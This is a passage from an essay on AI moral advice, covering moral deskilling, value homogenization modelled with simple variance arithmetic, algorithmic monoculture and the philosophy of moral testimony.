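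That pattern matters for the choice between the two original proposals. The artificial moral advisor relies heavily on deduction, starting from the user's criteria and working out what they imply. When the daughter says "it's his news to give," a Socratic assistant has to infer which principle she has in mind before it can find a case that challenges it. If models are weaker at this kind of inference, the Socratic design, which already demands more of the user, is also harder for a model to carry out. The result comes from open models of 2025, and the strongest systems have improved a great deal since then, so it is better evidence about which abilities to test than about what today's chatbots can do.

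Ratings can also mislead by being too low. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust moral advisors who give utilitarian advice and expect AI advisors to tend to give it. Some utilitarian advice is presumably right, at least when other moral theories agree with it. If people rate such advice lower because of the theory behind it, training a model on their ratings will teach it to avoid some correct answers.

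## The case that relying on AI advice erodes moral skill

Even excellent advice could harm the people who follow it if it leaves them out of practice. Shannon Vallor made this argument first about soldiers and then, in 2015, about digital technology more generally. She wrote before chatbots could give moral advice, so applying her argument to them takes some extra steps.

### Practical wisdom

Vallor works in virtue ethics, a tradition that starts from what makes a person good rather than from rules for right action, and whose main Western source is Aristotle. A virtue is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or courage, that reliably leads someone to act well. Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and foolhardiness. The right middle depends on the situation, and people have to learn to recognize it.

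In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) uses honesty as an example to explain how people learn moral skills. A beginner practises telling the truth under the guidance of someone who is already honest. With repetition she comes to see for herself why honesty is good, and she gets better at judging whom to tell, when, how and how much. Aristotle called this kind of judgment phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. People also use it to coordinate the virtues, for example when someone both honest and kind has to decide how much to say to a friend whose business is failing.

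Vallor concludes that moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. A manager may know how to break bad news gently but do so only when her boss is watching. Aristotle held that a virtuous person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character.

### Vallor's argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Good character, including practical wisdom, requires moral skills.
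2. People gain and keep moral skills only by using them repeatedly in real situations.
3. Some technologies take over the activities in which people get this practice, and nothing else makes up for it.
4. People who rely on those technologies therefore lose moral skills or never acquire them.
5. Their character therefore suffers, even if the technology does its job well.

The second half of premise 3 matters because Vallor treats deskilling as an empirical question that depends on how people use a given technology. She took the concept from the sociology of work, where Harry Braverman used it in 1974 to describe the effect of automated machine tools on machinists. But computers later freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work.

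Her most detailed example is automated weapons. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines could choose targets better than any soldier, without anger or fear. Officers would keep a veto, but they might have a fraction of a second to use it and hundreds of drones to oversee. They would also lack the expertise to use it well, because that requires having made many similar decisions and learned from the mistakes, and the machines would be making all of those decisions. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, defends the same view on the ground that soldiers normally acquire military virtues by repetition on the job.

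In 2015 Vallor added two civilian examples. One was following several streams of messages, videos and posts at once. Research she cited had found that people who do this a lot are more easily distracted, although distractible people may be drawn to it. The other was using robots to look after sick or elderly people. Caring for a parent both requires and teaches patience and empathy, so a son who leaves all of it to a robot loses that chance to develop them.

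Vallor also thinks technology can raise moral skill. A robot that did the heavy lifting could help an exhausted son continue as a caregiver. For the military, she suggests systems that give soldiers more information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on how well their decisions fit norms of honour and restraint. In both designs, people still make the decisions. She doubts that market forces would favour such designs without deliberate effort.

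The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extend the worry to everyday decisions at work, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. Yang (2026) explains in *Against Moral Deference* that they ask what would still be worrying if AI made these decisions more fairly than people do. They answer with Aristotle's view that human beings flourish partly by exercising reason well. A person who no longer has to make such judgments loses some competence and also some of the reasoning that is part of flourishing.

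Eisikovits and Feldman use the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, to illustrate how people can lose the chance to exercise moral judgment. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and Forer sentenced him to 11 months, with release during the day so that he could work. A higher court insisted on the two-year minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned because she could no longer use her own judgment. Her case didn't involve AI, but Eisikovits and Feldman think algorithms will put many other people in her position. They also expect people who exercise less judgment at work to become worse at it in private life.

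### What a chatbot takes over

An automated weapon would both make a decision and carry it out. Chatbot users still have to decide whether to follow the advice, so they keep more of their practice in moral judgment. How much they keep depends on what they ask for. Suppose a man lent £600 to a friend who promised to repay it "soon" and has since posted holiday photos.

| His request | What the chatbot takes over | What he still practises |
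|---|---|---|
| "What does she mean by 'soon'?" | Part of noticing, since it interprets her for him | Reasoning, judging and acting |
| "Is she treating me badly?" | Reasoning and judging | Noticing, and choosing what to do about it |
| "Should I ask for the money back?" | Reasoning and judging | Noticing, and raising it with her |
| "Write her a message about it." | Part of acting, and part of judging if he hasn't decided what to say | Sending it and dealing with her reply |
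| "What might I be missing?" | Part of noticing | Reasoning, judging and acting |
| "I think I should let it go. What's wrong with that?" | Part of reasoning | Judging, twice, because he has to reconsider his first answer |

A single request of any kind does little harm. The argument applies to someone who habitually makes requests of the second, third and fourth kinds. Even he would seem to keep his skill at noticing morally relevant details, since the chatbot has only what he types.

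In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue that paying attention well is a moral skill. People can get it right or wrong in what they attend to, how much, in what manner and for what reasons. For example, a swimmer near a small child struggling in shallow water may fail to look, or may look but be too absorbed in his lap time to respond quickly. It reflects better on him if the sight grips him than if he has to force himself to concentrate, and better if he attends for the child's sake than out of fear of legal trouble.

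Schuster and Lazar compare moral attention to a bicycle mechanic's skill. An expert mechanic notices worn teeth that will make the chain skip, while a novice sees only interlocking pieces of metal. People learn moral attention in a similar way, through trial, error and other people's reactions. A child may stare at someone in a wheelchair until she learns from instruction and irritated looks to pay a more respectful kind of attention.

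They mainly criticize recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on social media. They argue that people who let this software direct their attention will get worse at directing it themselves, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and correlational. Chatbots are different because the user chooses what to bring to them, but handing over reasoning and judging could still weaken noticing. The mechanic presumably learned to see worn teeth by repairing chains that had skipped. Likewise, someone who never works out why one broken promise matters and another doesn't may gradually stop noticing the ones that matter. This is a conjecture that only experiments can settle.

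Schuster and Lazar are more hopeful about language models than about recommender systems. They propose an assistant that would ask users what they value, discuss its selections with them and filter online content accordingly. Like the last two requests in the table, it would direct users' attention without making decisions for them.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Ess (2025) distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose abilities they had, from what he calls "no-skilling", in which they never get the chance to acquire them. He compares students who have ChatGPT write their essays to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copied answers from the back of the book and thought they were cheating the teacher.

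If a woman of 50 who has settled many quarrels without help relies on a chatbot for five years, she may become slower and less sure of herself, but she knows what it is like to think a problem through and can do it again. She can also recognise a glib answer. In Vallor's terms, she is a supervisor who once did the job. A boy of 14 who has consulted a chatbot since he was nine may have no such experience, and he may not realise that anything is missing.

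Children start by taking other people's word on moral questions. Aristotle thought they should follow others' good judgment first and form their own later. The danger is guidance that never tapers off. A parent may tell a six-year-old to own up to breaking a window, but ask a 12-year-old what she thinks she should do. A chatbot that answers every question will not shift from telling to asking unless someone designs it to.

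Never acquiring the skill is also worse for everyone else. Vallor points out that an army can cope with some officers who lack moral expertise, but risks catastrophe if nobody in the chain of command has it. Today, nearly every adult learned to make moral decisions before chatbots existed, and can correct both the machines and the young. That would change if whole generations grew up without the practice.

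### Does moral skill need this kind of practice?

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes Vallor's account of both skill and practice. Hovd objects to premise 1 on the grounds that Aristotle's three requirements for a virtuous act do not show that virtue is built on a separate foundation of skills. This objection only slightly weakens the deskilling argument, because Hovd accepts that moral skill could simply be the perceptive side of virtue and that the argument would work equally well on that reading.

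The objection to premise 2 is more serious. Vallor wrote in 2015 that soldiers' virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator", but only in war. Hovd replies that military courage is a form of ordinary courage, so a decent person who joins the army already has most of what she needs and has to learn how to apply it in a new setting. Most soldiers also see too little combat for it to form their character. And if only war could teach people to judge war, elected civilians would be unqualified to oversee the military.

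Hovd's best evidence is a case Vallor herself admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese hamlets of My Lai and My Khe. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians to protect them. He had grown up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them. He had also been a Boy Scout and had been active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks this upbringing may have prepared him for that day.

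Thompson's example counts against Vallor's fears about weapons, but it strengthens the case against heavy reliance on chatbots. If moral skill carries over from home to the battlefield, automating one profession leaves most moral training intact. But people ask chatbots about quarrels with relatives, friends and colleagues, and someone like Thompson learns moral judgment in these situations.

More recent evidence from war supports the same conclusion. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that drone pilots in Ukraine show that martial virtues still matter in ethical decisions. These pilots still make decisions despite being far from their targets, so distance from danger seems to threaten moral skill less than having nothing to decide.

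Another doubt about premise 2 is that people might learn moral judgment by purely intellectual means. If so, someone could improve by studying a chatbot's explanations without deciding anything herself. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for a research project led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, raises this possibility but provisionally answers that good judgment requires sensitivity to what matters morally, which people are unlikely to develop without experience. The answer may differ for different parts of moral skill. An explanation can teach someone why a promise outweighs a small inconvenience but is unlikely to teach her to stay composed when a friend starts to cry.

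### Institutions as the source of deskilling

Hovd keeps the idea of ethical deskilling but attributes it to a different cause. What a person can do depends partly on her surroundings. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket from six feet to twelve. This reduced the advantage of tall stars such as George Mikan, even though Mikan's body and technique were the same as before.

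Hovd thinks military technology can erode moral skill in a similar way. Drones made air strikes cheaper and less risky for the United States, so it carried out more of them. Officials defended the strikes as targeted and proportionate. In Hovd's view, they overlooked how the increase in strikes affected civilians, who now lived under constant threat from the sky. Officers could fail to see this even if their character hadn't changed, because their institution gave them neither an overview of the strikes nor the concepts they needed to recognise the harm. Hovd therefore expects ethical deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the strikes as a whole.

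The same thing could happen with AI advice. Someone may be good at telling from a written apology whether the writer is sorry. Once many people have chatbots write their apologies, careful wording is no longer a sign of remorse. The skill becomes less useful, even though the person who has it is as perceptive as ever and has never consulted a chatbot.

On Hovd's account, moving ethical knowledge from professionals' heads into procedures and technology is largely unproblematic if the purpose of professional ethics is to make institutions work well. A hospital that prevents more wrongs because of a good system has arguably lost nothing important. This reasoning does not carry over to private life. Schuster and Lazar argue that noticing a friend's low mood is part of being a good friend, even when nothing further comes of it. If a system did the noticing for both friends, they would have less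 of a friendship.

The institutional and individual accounts are compatible. In Forer's case, a legal rule prevented a judge from using her own judgment, and Eisikovits and Feldman would expect that ability to have weakened if she had stayed. Institutions influence how much practice people get, so employers and schools could protect moral skill by reserving some decisions for people.

### Responsibility as a safeguard

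Yang challenges the assumption that people will hand over their moral decisions at all. The argument concerns artificial moral agents, defined as systems that could choose their own ethical standards and act on them without real-time human intervention. Yang argues that even these systems could not be morally responsible for what they did, so punishing one would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and injured someone. Following Aristotle, Yang holds that responsible agents must control their actions and understand them. An advanced machine might control its actions, but understanding their moral meaning requires feelings such as fear, pity and shame, which Yang thinks a machine without consciousness cannot have.

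People would remain answerable for what they did with a machine's help, which would give them a reason to check its reasoning. Yang adopts a distinction from the philosophers Tsai and Ku between deferring to advice and heeding it, which means considering the advice carefully but making the decision oneself.

Yang goes further and argues that heeding AI advice can improve practical wisdom. A hospital committee allocating organs could have the AI compile medical data, flag inconsistencies and estimate survival, and spend its time deciding how to weigh length of life against quality of life. When members disagreed with the AI, they would have to examine the AI's reasoning, and they would learn something whether the mistake was theirs or the AI's.

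Yang also warns that small error rates compound. A system that is right 95% of the time gets five judgments in a row right about 77% of the time (0.95^5), and ten in a row less than 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error spoils the whole result. The same arithmetic applies to a person making ten judgments, so it is a better argument for having people and machines check each other than for trusting either alone.

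The weak point is the assumption that responsibility keeps people alert. Yang considers an objection from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed that a tired person may know that a walk would do her good and still settle in front of the television. Yang replies that moral decisions usually have higher stakes. But drivers of partly self-driving cars risk their own lives, and Schuster and Lazar cite research showing that they tend to stop monitoring the car once it performs well. Responsibility was also not enough to make some Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues think twice before sending scripted messages that they came to regret.

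Yang's safeguard should work best where people have to justify their decisions to someone, as members of a hospital committee do. A good colleague will not accept "the AI recommended it" as a reason. A person who asks a chatbot whether to cut off her brother has nobody to persuade. Yang accepts that children should not rely heavily on such systems but trusts adults to stay engaged, which seems too optimistic about adults who make decisions alone.

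### Priests, friends and books

People have always taken moral advice from others, including priests, and Aristotle thought moral learners needed good people to guide them. If taking advice were enough to erode moral skill, that skill should have disappeared long ago. Vallor herself notes that new technology attracts exaggerated fears, such as the worry in the 1920s that the telephone would isolate people and ruin their capacity for moral interaction.

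Schuster and Lazar face a similar objection about attention, since advertisers and politicians competed for it long before recommender systems did. They reply that few things before AI could combine a close friend's intimate knowledge of one person with a billboard's reach across a whole city. A chatbot advisor likewise has advantages that used to belong to separate sources of advice.

AI advice is always available. A friend is sometimes asleep, and after the fourth call about the same quarrel she may say that it is time to make up your own mind. Because people have to wait for a friend or are embarrassed to ask again, they handle many small problems alone. This may be the best practice they get. According to the Australian National University plan, people build the expertise they need for hard cases by dealing with simple ones.

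A chatbot can also tell people how a moral principle applies to their own situation. A book or a sermon may urge forgiveness, but people still have to decide whether that applies to a brother who has lied about money for ten years. Making that judgment is much of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom, and a chatbot will do it for them on request. Friends and priests give specific advice too, so this is new only in comparison with books and sermons.

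Confidence is the least distinctive of the three, since human advisers are often very sure of themselves too. But people usually know a human adviser's history and can discount, for example, marriage advice from someone who has divorced several times. A chatbot has no such history, and its fluent answers give few clues about when to doubt it. AI and Faith adds that people ask chatbots for counsel on matters such as forgiveness, although an AI system has no character in Aristotle's sense and does not care about outcomes. A friend who gives bad advice may have to see the consequences and may advise better next time.

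These differences undermine the comparison with human advisers only for heavy users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a serious dilemma twice a year, and argues with the reply, is doing roughly what people have long done with a trusted friend. But there are few precedents for asking every day about every awkward message, because human advisers would have run out of time or patience.

Giving moral advice also trains the person who gives it. A woman who asks her brother whether she was too hard on her son will probably get a similar question from him one day, and she will have to think it through. A chatbot never needs her advice, so if people consulted AI instead of one another, they would lose this practice. However, the survey by Zheng and colleagues suggests that religious Americans, at least, are adding AI to their human advisers rather than replacing them.

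## The case that shared AI advisors narrow the range of values

A woman who asks three friends whether to lend money to an unreliable brother may get three different answers, because her friends come from different families and hold different beliefs. If a million people ask the same chatbot questions like this, its answers will probably vary much less than their friends' answers would have.

The argument for value homogenization has four steps. First, a few companies' models advise a very large number of people. Second, those models favour similar values. Third, their advice moves people toward those values, if only slightly. Fourth, those people write posts, articles and messages that developers use to train later models, which therefore learn from a narrower range of views. Only experiments and surveys can settle how similar the models' values are and how far their advice moves people,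 but the argument's logic can be examined first.

### From training data to users and back

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, trace the cycle to the way language models work. A model that predicts likely text tends to reproduce what is common in its training data and lose what is unusual. That data over-represents English speakers, rich countries and well-off people, so the model's typical answer is closer to their views than to the middle of human opinion. Users adopt the model's phrasing and framing in their own writing, which then becomes training data for new models. Developers also train new models on text generated by existing ones, which continues the cycle without any human writer.

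Suppose a man asks a chatbot about moving home to look after his father. If most of its training text describes this as a decision to weigh against a career, the chatbot will probably present it that way, even if his family has never thought of it as a decision. Even if he moves home, if he later writes online about "the choice I made", future models will have one more training text that describes caring for a parent as optional.

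Small, closed communities also press their members to agree. Sourati and his co-authors reply that even in these groups, members come to differ through their experiences, whereas a system that everyone consults may give people a ready-made framing before such differences can form.

Much of the evidence in their review concerns language, and it applies only partly to values. In one experiment they describe, Indian participants who used AI for essays on topics such as food wrote more like Americans, with fewer references to local rituals. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI rewriting reduced the variance in the complexity of people's writing by 21–50% but kept the core content. A Catholic and a humanist could therefore send letters about forgiveness in a similar style and still disagree about when to forgive.

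### A simple model of shared advice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be a person's view of how much grown children owe their parents, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). An AI advisor recommends a, and the person gives this advice a weight of w. The person's new view is (1−w)x + wa.

If five people at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 each give a weight of 0.2 to an advisor at 6, they move to 2.0, 3.6, 5.2, 6.8 and 8.4. Variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, drops from 8 to 5.12. Each person's distance from the mean shrinks to 0.8 of its former size, so the variance shrinks to 0.8², or 64%, of its former value. In general, a weight of w multiplies the variance by (1−w)².

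The recommendation a does not appear in that factor, so an advisor at 2 would narrow the group exactly as much as one at 6, but would pull people toward a different value. Good advice therefore homogenizes as much as bad advice does. People whose views are furthest from the advisor's also move the most. With the advisor at 6, the person who started at 1 moves a full point, while the person at 5 moves only 0.2.

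Sycophancy can reverse the effect. If views are measured from the midpoint, they run from −5 to 5, and the advice can be written as a = kx, where x is the user's view. When k = 1, the advisor repeats each user's view and nothing changes. When k = 1.5, it exaggerates the view by half, so the new view is (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5)x, or 1.1x, and the variance rises by a factor of 1.21. The homogenization argument therefore holds only if advisors give users views more moderate than their own. A sycophantic chatbot might still make people's moral vocabulary more alike, for example by telling both sides of a family quarrel that they are right and describing each side's position in terms of "boundaries".

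With several advisors, the result depends on how people choose among them. If their choices are unrelated to their existing views, the new variance is (1−w)² times the variance among people plus w² times the variance among the advisors' recommendations. Even if the advisors disagree as widely as the users do, this gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68% of the original variance. That is hardly better than the 64% left by one shared advisor, because advice unrelated to a person's own view still pulls her towards the middle on average. More variety survives when people pick advisors who resemble them. If r is the correlation between users' views and their advisors', the share of variance that remains is 0.68 + 0.32r. Perfect matching preserves all the variance, but then nobody hears a different opinion.

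Small effects compound with repetition. After n rounds of the same advice, variance is multiplied by (1−w) to the power 2n. That calculation leaves out other influences, but people keep having children, changing jobs and meeting strangers. If w is 0.2 and such events add new differences equal to 10% of the original variance each round, variance settles at about 28% of its starting level, where V = 0.64V + 0.1. New differences of 36% per round would cancel out the narrowing.

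| Situation, with w = 0.2 | Variance as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| One shared advisor, consulted once | 64% |
| One shared advisor, consulted five times | 11% |
| One shared advisor, with 10% new variation each round, in the long run | 28% |
| Advisors as varied as their users, chosen at random | 68% |
| Advisors as varied as their users, r = 0.5 | 84% |
| Advisor that exaggerates each user's view by half | 121% |

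Variance can also miss the loss of rare views. Suppose equal groups hold each of the nine views from 1 to 9, which gives a variance of 6.67. Half of each group keeps consulting an advisor whose view is 2, and the other half an advisor whose view is 8, until everyone holds one of those two views. The variance has then risen to 9. Rare views also contribute little to variance. If ten people in a population of 10,000 start three standard deviations from the mean and move to it, the variance falls by about 1%, although a whole moral outlook may have vanished.

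A single scale leaves out people's reasons too. A Confucian and a utilitarian might both answer 8, one out of reverence for parents and the other because old people suffer when they are neglected. If a chatbot then persuades both that their reason is that they "made a commitment", and they still answer 8, their scores stay the same. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a measure better suited to this problem, arranging concepts in a tree and calculating how closely related two randomly drawn concepts are. They applied it to people's messages to ChatGPT, and the results are mixed and early.

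### When the advisor learns from the people it advises

The simple model leaves out the last step of the argument because it keeps the advice fixed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that step. In its model, each person repeatedly averages the views of the people she listens to, then mixes in the AI's output with a certain weight. The AI's output in turn moves towards a weighted average of everyone's current views, at a speed that depends on how often developers retrain it.

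In this kind of model, everyone ends up with the same view even without AI, as long as some chain of acquaintances connects them, so the model cannot show that AI causes people to agree. It does show how AI changes whose opinions the consensus reflects. The benchmark is the simple average of what each person knew at the start. A majority whose members mostly listen to one another already has too much influence by that standard, and an AI trained mainly on the majority's writing adds to it. Giving minorities more weight in training helps at first, but can overcorrect when the groups are highly segregated.

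Acemoglu and colleagues find that if an AI is retrained too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves on people learning from one another, because the AI keeps absorbing views it has just shaped. Local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably help, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Their model leaves out competition between several global systems, which is closer to today's market.

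Qiu and colleagues show how such a loop can make people confident and wrong. Each user has some evidence of her own and also trusts the advisor, which has learned partly from her. When the advisor repeats her opinion, she counts it as independent support, and the advisor then learns from her increased confidence. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the advisor's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the advisor. The group settles on a false answer if this product is above 1 and finds the true one if it is below 1. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

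However, people tend to give an individual voice less weight as the crowd grows, and they can check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents played members of the public and consulted an AI authority that had read their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. Language models played every part, so this result may reflect the behavior of chatbots more than that of people.

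### Mistakes that everyone shares

Using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which can lose a region its entire harvest to one disease. Most of the research concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe two firms that each hire one person. Each can rank candidates with its own method or with a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, but the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own methods.

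Moral advice can produce a similar result. Imagine five siblings who vote on whether to move their mother into a care home. (The numbers are again invented.) If each judges correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each sibling is right more often than before, but the family's decision is right only 80% of the time. The chance that all five are wrong, so that nobody objects, also rises from about one in 400 to one in five.

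Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the independence assumption is unrealistic, because people who share a culture also share biases. Recruiters, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The siblings grew up in the same house, so they would probably lose less by consulting one chatbot than the calculation suggests.

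Another concern is that the same people will lose out everywhere. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how far systems built from shared components exclude the same individuals, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

This reply does not apply to moral concern, because moral concern has no fixed number of places to fill. Suppose chatbots tended to underrate the claims of estranged parents. A father whose four children took advice from four different people might still hear from one child, but if all four asked the same chatbot, he might hear from none. His position is closer to that of job applicants who only have to pass a fixed threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that such applicants have a better chance if firms use different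 algorithms.

Market forces also limit the damage in hiring. A firm makes money by finding good candidates its rivals have overlooked, so it has a reason to look for other information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But people rarely gain in this way from noticing a duty that everyone else has missed, and may even be worse off for it.

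### Why moral variety might matter

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of diverse opinion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. The unpopular view may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even a false view is useful because it makes people defend their beliefs, which otherwise become dead dogma. Chatbots don't silence anyone, but Mill also worried that custom and public opinion can leave a view without defenders even when no law forbids it.

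Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living, so that others could see which worked. Hedden and Raghavan offer a mathematical version of this argument, and consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, 1,000 people in turn choose between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone abandons it and nobody learns it was better. If people are instead split into groups that see only their own results, the better option gets a separate chance in each group. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough people, a population with shared information is less likely to identify the better option than a divided one.

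The options could be two ways for siblings to divide a parent's care. If every chatbot recommended that whoever lives nearest should do most of the work, few families would learn how well a rota can work. But as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, a small minority who ignored the advice could try the rota and provide that experience for everyone. The model also requires results that people can observe, and although a family can tell whether a rota exhausts them, they can't tell whether it gives their parent what they owe.

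Moral progress has often begun with a few people whose views most of their contemporaries rejected. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. The Quaker meetings that received it took no action, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. An AI advisor trained on the respectable opinion of 1688 would presumably have told the four men they were wrong. It might also have carried their arguments to people who would never meet a Quaker, but only if someone had asked. Most rare moral views do not lead to progress, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will.

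Distinct traditions matter partly because they draw attention to different things. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite research in which Native American Menominee children often grouped animals by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Moral traditions can differ in a similar way. Someone raised to think of a family as one unit may notice how a move abroad will affect a grandmother, when someone raised to think about individual rights would not. Many people also value a tradition because it is theirs, which gives them a reason to maintain it but not to keep others in it. A young woman whose community expects her to marry at 18 may be glad that a chatbot told her about other ways to live.

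The most serious danger is that present values become fixed. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which certain beliefs or values become dominant and persist while alternatives fade or disappear, and mention slavery and racism as examples of what a population could converge on. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that the training cycle preserves today's norms in this way, but treats the effect on cultural diversity as an open question. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that cultures advance by building on earlier discoveries and that a loss of variation could slow this process.

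Every past society accepted some practices that later generations condemned, and the present one probably does too. However, developers can change a model's values in months, much faster than customs usually change, so AI advisors need not lock in today's values. A few companies would still have a great deal of influence over what replaced those values.

### The case for convergence

Moral progress sometimes consists of growing agreement. Opinions about slavery vary less than they did in 1688, and hardly anyone regrets that. Some disagreement also rests on error. For example, two sisters might disagree about whether to tell their brother that their father is dying, because one of them has misread the prognosis. A chatbot that corrects her removes a disagreement that nobody had reason to keep.

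The simple model helps separate good convergence from bad. Suppose people's views differ partly because of mistakes and partly because of reasonable differences in outlook. A shared recommendation shrinks both kinds of difference by the same factor, while correct information mainly shrinks the differences due to mistakes. Convergence is therefore much easier to defend when an advisor supplies survival figures than when it tells people what to do with them.

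Hedden and Raghavan also show that a single system can use the knowledge of many separate ones. They simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates and compared an ordinary shared algorithm, separate algorithms for each firm, and a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. The averaging system chose the best candidates, with the separate algorithms close behind and the ordinary shared algorithm further back. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such averaging systems are practical, because collecting all that information is expensive. Averaging also works only if someone keeps producing separate estimates, and people who adopt the average as their own opinion no longer do. The same limit would apply to a language model trained on the writing of many cultures, which might seem to be a moral version of the averaging system.

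Competition may preserve variety in some fields. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) argues that where markets reward novelty, as in art and creative writing, users of the same tools have an incentive to differ from one another. Novel moral views bring less reward. A manager with unusual views about what she owes her staff, for example, may only get into trouble with her employer.

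AI can also introduce ideas that no human had. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of professional players' decisions in the board game Go had barely improved since 1950, but rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion, in 2016. Players adopted some of the program's moves and developed new ones that neither humans nor AlphaGo had played before. In Go, though, the rules determine who wins, so a program can play against itself and learn which strange moves are good. Moral advice has no such test, and developers who train chatbots on human text and human ratings are likely to get more familiar answers.

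Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist and one of Brinkmann's co-authors, has observed that globalization has reduced some large-scale kinds of diversity, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. Liu Xia (2026) reports this in *AI与人* ("AI and People"), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Liu also attributes cultures' resistance to sameness to people's wish to be unique, and notes that many writers now avoid words that sound like AI.

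Writers can easily avoid a word because they can recognise it. Someone who has absorbed a chatbot's view of forgiveness may not know that millions of others have too, so a wish to be different may not lead them to reconsider it. Acerbi's point about new cultures is more promising, and it corresponds to the new variation in the simple model. Variety lasts if communities produce differences as fast as shared advice removes them. A fall in the number of languages alongside a rise in small subcultures does not show which is faster for moral values, because a new subculture may have its own music and slang but share its neighbours' ideas about what people owe their parents.

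## Is anything lost if people act rightly on advice they do not understand?

A patient can take a pill on a cardiologist's word and lose nothing important by not knowing how it works. It seems odder to give up meat because a friend says that eating it is wrong, without knowing why. Alison Hills (2013) uses the meat example in *Moral Testimony* to introduce a puzzle. People don't mind trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer, or talking the question through with her, but it seems odd to adopt her moral conclusion on her word alone. Yet if she is reliable, refusing to believe her means turning down knowledge.

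Some philosophers, known as pessimists, think moral deference is generally bad. Optimists think it is often fine and explain the odd cases in some other way. Much of the disagreement about AI advice depends on who is right. Optimists mainly need to ask whether an AI advisor gives good advice, while pessimists think its users can lose something even when the advice is flawless.

### What moral understanding involves

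Hills, who first made the pessimist case in 2009, argues that deference leaves people without moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a stain that was there before he moved in. This was wrong because she charged him for damage he didn't cause. Someone who understands that can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
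2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong from the fact that he paid for damage he didn't cause;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a manager who docks a new employee's pay for a predecessor's mistake;
5. say why the landlord's act was wrong, given that it was;
6. say why the manager's act was wrong, given that it was.

Someone who reads a chatbot's verdict on the landlord and the reason for it may know why the landlord was wrong but still not know how to judge the manager. Hills therefore thinks understanding resembles know-how. People usually can't pass it on just by talking, and the learner has to develop it through practice, as Vallor says of moral skill in general.

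Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge the next case correctly. She also thinks an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills imagines someone who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and his customers get their money, but he is following an instruction, and he could presumably have followed a bad one just as easily.

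Hills makes a similar claim about character. In a 2009 passage quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she calls the virtuous person "her own moral compass", as opposed to someone who merely has access to one. A good chatbot gives a person this kind of access.

Hills accepts that some people with poor moral judgment would do better to find a reliable adviser and follow instructions. They are like someone who can never stop at one glass of wine, and so shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who has one and stops.

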